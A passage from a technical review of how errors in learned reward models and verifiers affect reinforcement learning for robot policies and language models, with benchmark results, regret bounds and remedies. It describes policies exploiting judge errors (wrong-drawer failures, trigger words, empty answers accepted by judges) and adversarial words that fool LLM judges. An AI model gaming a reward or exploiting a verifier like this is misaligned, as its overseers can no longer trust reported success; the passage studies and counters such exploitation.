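The result also depends on where the test episodes come from. About 1,000 of the 2,831 were attempts by robot policies. The rest came from successful demonstrations, many of which Lee and colleagues turned into failures by cutting the video short or changing the instruction. They made training data the same way. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model without these artificial failures, its error on the whole benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on the policies' attempts hardly changed (from 0.806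 to 0.797).

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested a yes-or-no success detector. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2% on 268 attempts by a type of robot arm that also appeared in its training data, and 78.2% on 459 attempts from unfamiliar labs and robots. Youden's J, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, therefore fell from 0.90 to 0.56. The lower value is compatible with any false-positive rate from 0 to 44%, so for a policy that succeeds in 5% of attempts, the detector's precision could be anywhere from about 11% to 100%. Chen found that the detector often underestimated the chance of success on the unfamiliar robots, which suggests that many of its errors were false negatives.

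The same tests included Robometer. On the unfamiliar robots, its AUROC was 0.818, but at a threshold of 0.5 its balanced accuracy was only 59.8%, which gives a J of 0.20. Robometer ranked attempts fairly well, but applying the threshold discarded much of that information. Training on the raw score would avoid this problem.

Chen also collected 200 videos from the robotics community but left 65 of them out of the accuracy figures because the person labelling them couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded. A reward model has to score such attempts during training, so its accuracy on the clear cases probably overstates how accurate it would be there. In tests by Liang and colleagues, RoboReward missed 31% of recorded failures and Robometer missed 23%, which are the closest figures to a false-positive rate for these two models.

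### From test scores to trained robots

In three simulated manipulation tasks, Lee and colleagues saved a reward model at several stages of its training, measured each version's error on held-out episodes, and trained a policy with each one. Versions with smaller errors produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

They also trained policies on a real robot arm with two reward models and with a person's verdicts. The instructions were to move a toy monkey onto a towel and to "pull the drawer out". The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

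| Reward | Benchmark error | Monkey | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Person's verdicts | | 75% | 90% |

The model with the smaller error trained the better policy on both tasks, but two models are only weak evidence that the benchmark can rank rewards in general. Benchmark error also doesn't predict what will go wrong on a particular task. RoboReward-8B raised success to 80% here, but in the drawer experiment of Luo and colleagues it also made the arm open the wrong drawer more often. Its benchmark error was the same in both cases, but "open the middle drawer" requires the model to tell drawers apart, unlike "pull the drawer out".

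*The Right Kind of Wrong* tested the link on real tasks, with less encouraging results. The study adapted Robometer using failures from four sources: an operator guiding the arm by hand, a policy's own attempts, videos of human hands, and simulation. It then evaluated the rewards on 250 attempts at five tasks by two policies that had supplied none of the training failures. People had given each attempt partial credit from 0 to 1.

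For three of the tasks, the study trained π₀, the general-purpose policy from the bowl experiment, with the original Robometer and the four adapted versions, giving 15 pairs of reward and task. The policy's success rate had a correlation of 0.40 with how well the reward ranked attempts and 0.24 with the reward's AUROC. Neither correlation is statistically significant. The 95% interval around 0.40 runs from about −0.14 to 0.76, so the data are compatible with a strong link or with none.

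The tests did identify one bad reward. On a cup-stacking task, the original Robometer predicted about 50% progress before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups were already stacked. Training with it cut the success rate from 45% to 5%. The rate fell even though the reward also included a person's verdict on whether each attempt had succeeded, so the drop must have come from the progress scores.

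The scores were less useful for comparing the better rewards. On a pouring task, the reward adapted with simulated failures still behaved much like the original on the test episode that the study examined closely. But the policy trained with the adapted reward succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 35% for the policy trained with the original.

The study's design would weaken any correlation. Each success rate came from 20 trials, so a policy with a true rate of 60% could easily score from 40% to 80%. The study had also used the 250 attempts to choose how much data to adapt each reward with, which left few poor rewards in the comparison. Lee and colleagues included an unadapted model and early versions, so their rewards varied much more in quality. Both correlations may therefore have the same explanation, that tests can separate bad rewards from good ones but not good ones from each other.

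Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, found a case in which the reward model with the best test score led to a worse policy. They wanted a reward model that lowers its progress estimate when a robot loses progress, for example by dropping a cup. They trained one version on elapsed time in successful attempts, another on comparisons between moments before and after such a setback, and a third on both. The test measured how often each version lowered its estimate as required on 46 attempts in which the robot lost progress and never recovered it.

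| Training signal | Comparisons satisfied | Average range of scores within an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 41.6% | 0.593 |
| Comparisons | 58.9% | 0.002 |
| Both | 54.5% | 0.510 |

The version trained only on comparisons ordered the moments best, but its scores were almost constant. The policy's extra reward was the change in score from one step to the next, so this version added almost no reward. Policies trained with the combined version did better on all four simulated tasks. The test measured only the direction of each change, while the learning algorithm depended on both direction and size.

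### Accuracy thresholds for language-model judges

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers that compare a language model's answer with a reference answer. Its main test set has 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, with human-checked labels. A harder set contains 1,000 answers on which five strong models split three to two. The researchers then used several of the verifiers as rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics.

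Gupta and Joshi report that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse than it was before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. The table shows the four language-model judges. Because the main set is evenly balanced, J = 2 × accuracy − 1.

| Judge | Accuracy, main set | J, main set | Accuracy, hard set | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | 33.9% | Worse |
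| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | 51.5% | Worse |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | 72.4% | Better |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | 84.3% | Better |

The thresholds are the accuracies of the two middle judges. The experiment had no judge between 81% and 92% and trained only one policy, so the turning point could lie anywhere in that gap and could differ for another model.

The two weaker judges are a problem for predicting training results from a benchmark. In Rad and colleagues' Python experiment, where the errors were random, even a J of 0.3 led to improvement, so a J of 0.62 should easily have been enough.

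One possible explanation is that J was lower on the answers that mattered in training. Only 29.1% of the answers in the hard set are right, so a judge that rejected everything would score 70.9%. Llama-3.2-3B scored only 33.9%, so it must have accepted at least 52% of the wrong answers, and its J was at most 0.07. If it accepted fewer than about 88% of the right answers, its J was negative. The two better judges must have had a positive J even on this set. Yan and colleagues chose answers that had divided other judges, so the hard set overstates how often judges ordinarily err, but a policy in training might also produce many such answers. The weak judges might instead have made systematic errors that the policy learned to exploit, in which case J is the wrong measure.

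Higher accuracy doesn't always bring a better policy. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier was more accurate than the original in tests but did worse in training. Gupta and Joshi describe two similar cases. One verifier was far more accurate than a rule-based checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. A judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark, yet it trained better policies.

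### Why a small average error guarantees little

These mismatches have a mathematical basis. Let ε be the average size of a reward's error on the starting policy's rollouts, with all rewards between 0 and 1. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) points out that guaranteeing low regret (the loss of true reward compared with the best policy) requires some limit on the reward's error. But a small ε alone does not guarantee low regret.

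Suppose 20% of the starting policy's rollouts are successes, and in 0.1% the arm fails with its gripper hiding the front of the drawer. The learned reward gives successes 0.99, hidden-drawer failures 1 and all other failures 0. Its average error is

ε = 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.003.

If the policy can learn either to succeed every time or to hide the drawer every time, maximising this reward leads it to always hide the drawer. It then never succeeds, so its regret is 1, the largest possible value. Making the hidden-drawer failure rarer and moving the score for success closer to 1 would bring ε arbitrarily close to zero, but regret would stay at 1.

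The example depends on the failure being rare at the start. If every possible outcome made up at least a share m of the starting rollouts, the error on any one outcome could not exceed ε/m. *PoEM* (2026) uses the fact that a reward with a limited error on every outcome misjudges the value of any policy by no more than that limit. The learned reward could then overrate its favourite policy by at most ε/m and underrate the best policy by at most the same amount, so

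regret ≤ 2ε/m.

With ε = 0.003 and m = 0.1, regret is at most 0.06. With m = 0.001, the limit is 6, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1.

Predicting how the policy will fail also requires what theorists call *coverage*, which is how often the starting policy already does what the trained policy will do. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) measures it for a policy that always gives the same response to a prompt. The coefficient is 1 divided by the starting policy's probability of giving that response, averaged over prompts. A policy that always hides the drawer has a coefficient of 1,000, while one that always succeeds has a coefficient of 5. Small errors on the starting rollouts are therefore much better evidence about the policy that always succeeds than about the one that always hides the drawer.

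A KL penalty improves the guarantee by keeping the policy near its starting point. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty coefficient of β, the exponential tilt makes no rollout more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the starting policy. If the average error on the starting policy's rollouts is ε, the average error on the trained policy's rollouts is therefore at most exp(1/β) × ε. At 1/β = 2, an error of 0.003 can grow to at most 0.022. At 1/β = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the bound is far above 1, the largest possible error, and guarantees nothing.

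Both limits describe the worst case. In the drawer example, the hidden-drawer failure would become more common than success only at a 1/β of about 530, because the two scores are close and the failure starts out rare. The mathematics shows that a bad result is possible despite a low average error, not that it is likely.

### Two detectors with the same 5%

Detectors with the same error rates can also lead to different outcomes when false positives are fairly common. For example, a drawer policy might succeed in 20% of its rollouts, and two detectors might each reject a random 10% of successes and accept 5% of failures. The first accepts each failure with a 5% probability, whatever the arm did. The second accepts every failure in which the gripper stops in one particular position in front of the drawer, and no others. Initially, 5% of failures end in that position.

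The two detectors have the same J (0.85), precision (82%) and AUROC (.925) on the starting policy's rollouts, but the exponential tilt gives very different results for them as training strengthens. The table shows false-positive rates measured on the trained policy's failures.

| 1/β | Success, random errors | False-positive rate, random errors | Success, one position | False-positive rate, one position |
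|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 58% | 5% | 53% | 28% |
| 5 | 95% | 5% | 73% | 89% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 5% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 5% | 40% | Nearly 100% |

With the second detector, a policy that fails by stopping in the right position earns a reward of 1, while a success earns only 0.90 on average. This failure first replaces the other failures and then replaces success.

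An engineer could tell the two detectors apart before training by watching the failures they accept. A test of 500 rollouts would contain about 400 failures, and each detector would accept about 20 of them. For the second detector, all 20 would show the gripper in the same place. Real detectors are likely to fall between the two, with errors more common in some positions than others.

### How error rates change during training

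A false-positive rate can also rise without exploitation, because the policy's mistakes change as it improves. Suppose a detector accepts 2% of clumsy failures and 50% of near misses. At first, 10% of rollouts succeed, 85% are clumsy failures and 5% are near misses, so the detector accepts 4.7% of all failures. Later, 90% succeed, 5% are clumsy failures and 5% are near misses. The false-positive rate is now 26% because near misses make up half of all failures, though they are still 5% of rollouts.

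The share of all rollouts that are accepted failures is a better warning sign. It falls from 4.2% to 2.6% in this example, but rises from 4% to 35% by 1/β = 10 with the second detector in the previous comparison.

The evidence on real and planted errors is mixed, and the largest change in a general-purpose judge's false-positive rate was measured outside training. In work that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge without reference answers had a false-positive rate of 32% on answers from weak models and 83% on answers from strong ones. This comparison was between different models, not stages of one model's training. The table also includes cases that researchers followed during training.

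| Verifier | Change | Measured during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without reference answers | False-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% with stronger models | No |
| Reward for matching the model's most common answer | Reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% in about 260 steps | Yes |
| Model that scores reasoning steps, trained beforehand | Accuracy fell | Yes |
| Planted tolerance for near-misses, Egashira and colleagues | False-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 | Yes |
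| Python tests that accept some wrong programs | Wrong programs went from 14.5% to 15.2% of those rewarded | Yes |

The second row is a special case because the policy's own answers determine the reward, so any change in the policy also changes the verifier. For judges that have a reference answer, Gupta and Joshi treat drift as a hypothesis. The Python tests show that drift doesn't always happen, at least when the model learns little.

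False negatives can be just as uneven. The judge without reference answers rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. Its overall false-negative rate would therefore depend on which problems the policy could solve at the time of the test.

### Measurements that help to predict the outcome

A single figure for all failures can lead to the wrong prediction, as the initial error rate did for the one-sided tolerance. It can also hide the failure that matters, as Robometer's overall AUROC did in the drawer task.

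When errors are random, the sign of J predicts the direction of learning, as it did in the Python experiment. The results from *VerifyBench* suggest that anyone using J with a real judge should measure it on the policy's own answers and check that the errors don't follow a pattern.

When errors do follow a pattern, the most useful quantity is the average score of each kind of failure relative to the scores of the rollouts it competes with. Before training, Luo and colleagues used it to predict all three results in their cube-stacking task. This requires knowing which kinds of failure to look for and having enough examples of each. The drawer policy's 512 test rollouts included 72 wrong-object failures, which was more than enough. But a failure that occurs once in 1,000 rollouts has a 60% chance of not appearing in a test of that size, and it would appear about five times in a training run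 of 5,040 rollouts.

How easily the policy can reach an error also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that in the experiments with trigger phrases, the loss of accuracy followed the product of the phrase's conditional advantage and its initial frequency. They also describe an experiment with eight biases planted in a language-model judge. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps, taking longer with biases less related to the task. They never exploited the other two.

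A successful attack on a judge shows that a weakness exists, but a policy may not find it, because an attacker can try inputs that the policy would never produce. In one set of attacks that Gupta and Joshi review, specially chosen words pushed the false-positive rate above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic additions to an answer produced rates of 27.5% to 58% on judges built from Llama models, and at most 23% on those built from Qwen and Gemma models.

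Whether a policy collapses can be a matter of chance. In another experiment in the review, researchers trained a policy on competition mathematics with a yes-or-no judge, using ten random seeds. Five of the ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. The judge and the starting policy were the same in every run, so measuring them could at best have given the odds of collapse.

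## What reduces the harm?

Developers can reduce the harm by making the judge stricter, training it on more examples of failure, correcting its scores, or changing how the policy learns from those scores. Each remedy works best against particular errors, so choosing one requires some idea of which errors are in the reward.

### Accepting fewer attempts

The easiest remedy is to raise the threshold for accepting an attempt as successful. *VLAW* improves a robot policy by generating videos of possible attempts with a world model and training the policy to imitate those that a vision-language model accepts. The researchers compared the vision-language model's direct answers with their own hand labels for 40 trajectories.

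| | Model answered yes | Model answered no |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 15 | 7 |
| Failure | 8 | 10 |

The false-positive rate was 44% and Youden's J was only 0.24. Successes made up 55% of all trajectories and 65% of those the filter accepted, so filtering would have improved the training data only slightly. Requiring a probability above 0.8 for the word "yes" substantially reduced the number of false positives.

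A strict threshold suits this system because a missed success does little harm. The policy doesn't train on it, and the world model can generate more attempts. After two rounds, the policy's average success rate on five real tasks rose from 46.0% to 86.8%, compared with 75.2% for a policy that imitated only successful real attempts. But the researchers didn't train a policy with the direct yes-or-no answers for comparison, so the threshold's contribution to this gain is unknown.

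No threshold can separate failures from successes that score the same. In the selector experiments on the drawer task, Luo and colleagues changed the threshold in Robometer's published recipe from .6 to .5 and to .7. At both settings, a wrong-object failure still received more reward than a success in at least about 85% of comparisons.

Rewording the instruction can also make a judge stricter. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, automated this with a handful of demonstrations, three per task in simulation. They cut each demonstration off at every time step, which gives many clips that end before the task is done and some that end after. One vision-language model judges the clips. A second sees some of the mistakes and proposes a new instruction, which replaces the old one if it raises

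(share of failures rejected) + 0.01 × (share of successes accepted).

This objective puts almost all its weight on avoiding false positives. An instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and a search that finds such an instruction rarely goes on to find a better one. The researchers therefore ran ten searches of 100 steps for each task and kept the best result.

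The new instructions often describe what the judge should see, as in "the nut (a gray circular object)". One instruction described a blue stick as red, apparently because the model perceived it that way.

On a can-moving task, the search reduced the false-positive rate from 26.1% to 0 but also reduced the true-positive rate from 100% to 68.8%. J therefore fell from 0.74 to 0.69, so choosing by J would have meant keeping the original instruction. Yet the policy trained with the new instruction did better. This is some evidence for prioritizing precision over J when a policy can exploit the errors, although the rates come from the same few demonstrations that guided the search.

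The rewritten instructions also raised policies' success rates on four other simulated tasks, by up to 40%. When a real robot arm had to put a lid on a pot, the policy trained with the rewritten instruction did about as well as one trained with a hand-defined test of success. After around 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

All the failures in this search are successful attempts that are not yet finished. They can teach the judge to wait until the can is in place, but none shows the arm dropping the can or moving the wrong object. Gumbsch and colleagues also warn that an instruction tuned to a few demonstrations may stop working if the visual conditions change.

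Rewording the instruction may not help if the reward model ignores the relevant word. Luo and colleagues tried to make Robometer distinguish a middle drawer from a top one by scoring each rollout under an instruction for each drawer, then subtracting the top-drawer score from the middle-drawer score. Successful rollouts, which opened the middle drawer, scored higher under the top-drawer instruction (.75) than under the middle-drawer one (.68), while wrong-object failures scored about the same under both. Subtracting the scores therefore made the ranking worse, usually placing successes below wrong-object failures (AUROC .19).

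### Training the judge on failures

Training a reward model requires examples of failure, but labelling them takes time. Xu and Denil, in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, used the agent's own attempts without labels. Adversarial imitation learning treats all these attempts as failures, so it mislabels successes once the agent starts to succeed. Xu and Denil instead assume that a share η of the attempts are successes, without knowing which ones.

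Suppose a classifier pays a penalty for accepting a rollout that is labelled a failure. Labelling every one of the agent's attempts a failure gives an average penalty that mixes real failures with successes. The successes' part can be estimated from demonstrations and subtracted:

(1 − η) × (penalty on failures) = (penalty on all attempts) − η × (penalty on successes).

If η is 0.2 and the average penalties are 0.7 on the agent's attempts and 3.0 on the demonstrations, successes account for 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.6 of the 0.7. Subtracting that leaves 0.1 from real failures, so the classifier already rejects most of them. Without the subtraction, training would keep pushing it to reject the successes as well. A large network can overfit until the estimated penalty on failures becomes negative. The real penalty can't be negative, so the method limits how far the estimate can fall.

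Xu and Denil also use this method to filter a learned reward. They train a second classifier to recognise states similar to those with reliable reward labels, and set the reward to 0 in all other states. This protects against false positives in unfamiliar states. They tested both uses on a simulated walking figure and a simulated arm that lifted or stacked objects, and reported large improvements over adversarial imitation and ordinary reward learning.

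The method assumes a fixed η, but the share of successes rises as the policy improves. If η is set too high, the method subtracts too much and the classifier becomes more likely to accept failures. The filter also doesn't correct errors in familiar states. For example, if the labelled data include open drawers, it may not reject a rollout that opens the wrong one.

Newer reward models are trained on failures made from successful videos. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on videos paired with the wrong instruction and on videos that run partly backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. These examples can teach a model to notice a different task or a loss of progress, but an arm that smoothly opens the wrong drawer shows neither. RoboReward's training data also include mismatched instructions, but Luo and colleagues found the same weakness in RoboReward-8B. When the instruction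 named the top drawer, the model graded rollouts that opened the middle drawer slightly higher than rollouts that opened the top one, at 4.91 out of 5 against 4.83.

Tian and colleagues argue that altered copies of successful demonstrations cannot represent the failures that occur when a robot responds to its own mistakes. One model they tested, which had learned from expert demonstrations and altered copies of them, gave rising scores while a robot spilled nuts outside a plate. They want companies and laboratories to release the failed attempts already recorded during normal work, and they see simulated failures as a supplement.

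One study gave GPT-5 examples of failure before asking it to score robot videos, then measured accuracy as how often its scores ranked two attempts in the same order as a human evaluator. Written descriptions of failures made little difference. Adding videos raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up an object. On pouring and tool use, videos were not enough, but adding example scores for each moment of a failed attempt raised accuracy by about 10%.

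Without these examples, the three models Tian and colleagues tested ranked only 52% to 62% of tool-use pairs correctly, and guessing would give 50%, so even a 10% improvement leaves a weak judge. They also measured only rankings and did not train policies on the improved scores.

*VLAW* gives a clearer before-and-after comparison, although it concerns a world model rather than a judge. The researchers replayed recorded actions in the model and checked 50 clips in which the robot interacted with an object. After training on expert attempts, the model predicted success in 11 of the 20 clips in which the robot had actually failed. After training on the policy's own attempts as well, it predicted success in only 1 of them. Its correct predictions of success fell only from 28 to 26 of the 30 successful clips, so J rose from 0.38 to 0.82.

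This improvement came from attempts by the policy in training, including its failures. A later policy may fail in new ways, so *VLAW* collects 50 more real attempts per task in each round and updates the world model. That helps with drift but requires regular work on a real robot.

### Testing the result by touching it

Some failures are invisible to a camera. A screw may look tight but turn easily, and a stack of blocks may fall at the first push. *Training Robots to Evaluate Robots* (2022) trained a second policy to reveal such faults by interacting with what the first policy had done. The result of this interaction is the first policy's reward. The experiments covered locking a door and stacking weighted blocks in simulation, and tightening a screw on a real robot.

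Active checks can expose a failure that looks like success, but they take extra robot time and may disturb the result. They also don't resolve an ambiguous goal. Tugging on the upper drawer confirms that it opens, but the judge may still not know that the instruction meant the middle one.

### Checking the reward before training

Luo and colleagues turned their explanation of the drawer results into a check that requires no policy training:

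1. Run the starting policy on a fixed set of test scenes.
2. Label each rollout a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the proposed reward.
4. Compare the average score of wrong-object failures with the average for the rollouts they compete with. If the first is higher, expect training to make those failures more common.

As before, wrong-object failures compete with all rollouts on the drawer task and with target stacks on the stacking task. The check's prediction was correct in all nine studies of full-network training. The table lists the average scores and the change in wrong-object failures. "Re-rendered" refers to a repair described below.

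| Task and reward | Wrong-object score | Competing score | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | .61 | .32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | .95 | .79 | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | .70 | .63 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, second starting policy | .70 | .34 | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | .19 | .27 | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, target first | .67 | .55 | 20% → 69% |
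| Stacking, target second | .52 | .73 | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first, two decoy colours | .45 | .67 | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first, re-rendered Robometer | .01 | .55 | 20% → 0% |

The small rise in the fifth row doesn't count against the check, because training on the true reward produced the same rise. Luo and colleagues made seven of the nine predictions before training. The other two were for the drawer studies with the ordinary Robometer reward, whose results the check was meant to explain.

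The check needs 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. That is few enough that a person could label them from video if no simulator is available. The check can also be more informative than AUROC. Across five selector runs on the drawer task, the measured rise in wrong-object failures had a correlation of .80 with the gap between the wrong-object score and the overall average, but only .10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures. Five runs are too few to estimate either correlation precisely.

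Nine correct predictions from two related tasks don't show how well the check would work elsewhere. Using the check also requires someone to identify the failure and its competitors in advance, and average scores predict the direction of change only when optimisation is weak.

### Repairing the score

When the check predicts trouble, one option is to train a task-specific classifier. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 drawer rollouts with success labels from the simulator. Three quarters of the rollouts came from policies in earlier development runs, so the classifier's training data included failures that occur during policy training.

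In the earlier comparison from the second starting policy, training on this classifier raised success almost twice as much as training on Robometer, without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying the two scores gave no measurable benefit over using the classifier alone. However, the classifier needs a new set of labels for every task, and it may still have errors that didn't appear in its training rollouts.

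The re-rendered reward needs no success labels. After a rollout, the simulator restores the scene at each of the eight moments in Robometer's input. It moves every object not mentioned in the instruction back to its initial position, leaves the robot and the mentioned object in place, and renders the image again. Robometer then scores the altered images with the original instruction.

If the arm has opened only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer back in its starting position and the middle drawer still shut, so the rollout no longer looks like a success. If the arm has opened the middle drawer, that drawer stays open in the images and the rollout keeps its reward.

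Three drawer runs with this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same as training on the drawer's true position. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had raised wrong-object stacks to 69%, the repair eliminated them in all three runs. Successes out of 128 rose from 24 to between 102 and 106.

Luo and colleagues also tested the three drawer policies on the real arm without further training. The policies opened the wrong drawer in 13 of 120 trials, compared with 29 of 120 for the policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores, a difference of 13.3 percentage points with a margin of error of 10.0. Successes were nearly equal, at 22 and 21. However, the researchers ran the new trials after the others instead of mixing them in random order.

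Two controls help explain why the repair works. The first re-rendered the images without moving anything back. Wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks, which shows that the repair works because of the reset, not the extra rendering.

The second control used a simpler rule that gave a reward of 0 whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 millimetre. On the drawer task, the starting policy had disturbed another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, so the rule removed the reward from nearly all of them. After training, successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512.

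Re-rendering avoids this problem by ignoring what happened to the other objects, so it can't discourage side effects. If the arm opens both drawers, the altered images hide the upper one, and the rollout can earn full reward. The share of rollouts in which the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres still rose by 4.7 points, about the same as with the true reward. Re-rendering also doesn't help when the arm handles the right object badly, for example by almost putting it in the right place.

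The larger limitation is that training needs a simulator that can restore and edit the scene. In the drawer task, such a simulator can also measure how far the middle drawer has opened, which gives a reliable reward without Robometer. Re-rendering is therefore most useful for simulated tasks where it is easy to identify the named object but hard to write a test for success. The trained policy can then run on a real robot, but putting the other objects back in the recorded images is harder with a real scene.

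### Changing how the policy learns

Under the exponential tilt, a KL penalty only limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. It doesn't change which outcomes become more likely at first, because that depends on how the reward scores them.

As a rough illustration, suppose every drawer outcome receives its average Robometer score. Successes start at 17% of outcomes and score .64, wrong-object failures start at 14% and score .61, and the rest score about .18. At 1/β = 3, the tilt raises successes to 36% and wrong-object failures to 27%. With a penalty three times as strong, they rise only to 23% and 18%. The stronger penalty prevents much of the increase in wrong-object failures, but also much of the increase in successes.

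Luo and colleagues saw a similar pattern during training from the second starting policy. After 10, 20, 30 and 40 rounds, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points, while success had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points. Stopping after any of these rounds would have left more wrong-object failures than at the start.

A stronger penalty is more useful when the rewarded failure starts out rare, because the penalty can keep the policy from ever reaching that failure. It can also stop training before the highest-scoring failures begin to replace successes. But it can't repair a reward that gives a common failure almost the same score as a success.

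Another change to learning corrects for known error rates. As shown earlier, random errors make the average reward F + J × (true reward), where F is the false-positive rate. Replacing each observed reward r with

(r − F) / J

therefore recovers the true reward on average. For the detector that accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures, an accepted rollout would receive 1.12 and a rejected one −0.06. Failures would average 0 and successes 1.

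Subtracting F makes no difference for algorithms that subtract the group's average reward. Dividing by J makes the updates larger, but standard GRPO cancels this too when it divides by the group's standard deviation. This agrees with Egashira and colleagues, who say that the correction in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) recovered performance lost to random errors but was effectively a change in learning rate.

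Scaling up the reward restores the intended balance with a fixed KL penalty, but it magnifies the noise as well as the signal. It also doesn't correct systematic errors. An accepted wrong-object failure and an accepted success both receive a reward of 1.12, so the reward still doesn't push the policy toward the success.

GRAFT, a method from October 2026, is meant to contain the damage from specific exploits by confining updates from detected hacks to parameters that engineers can remove afterwards. It does not protect against false positives that the detector misses.

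Egashira and colleagues tested a more direct remedy on their arithmetic task, alternating the faulty verifier with an exact one during training. Using the exact verifier once every 10 steps turned most plateaus into delays, so accuracy ended close to where it would have been with a clean reward. With the trigger word "python", which had caused a collapse, this schedule only slowed the collapse slightly. Preventing it required using the exact verifier every 2 steps.

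In most cases the models kept producing the trigger, and the faulty verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 1, but the models had learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic. Once the faulty verifier accepted every answer, all the rewards in a group were equal, so the model learned only from the steps that used the exact verifier. But if the model has almost stopped giving right answers by the time of an exact check, there may be none to reward. This could explain why the collapsing runs needed more frequent checks.

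The amount of work checking takes depends on how hard it is to get a trusted verdict. In a 500-step arithmetic run with 256 answers per step, checking every tenth step requires 12,800 exact verdicts, and checking every other step requires 64,000. For a drawer run of 40 rounds, the same schedules would require true labels for 504 or 2,520 rollouts. A person watching videos might be able to label 504, but 2,520 is half the labelling that the learned reward was supposed to replace.
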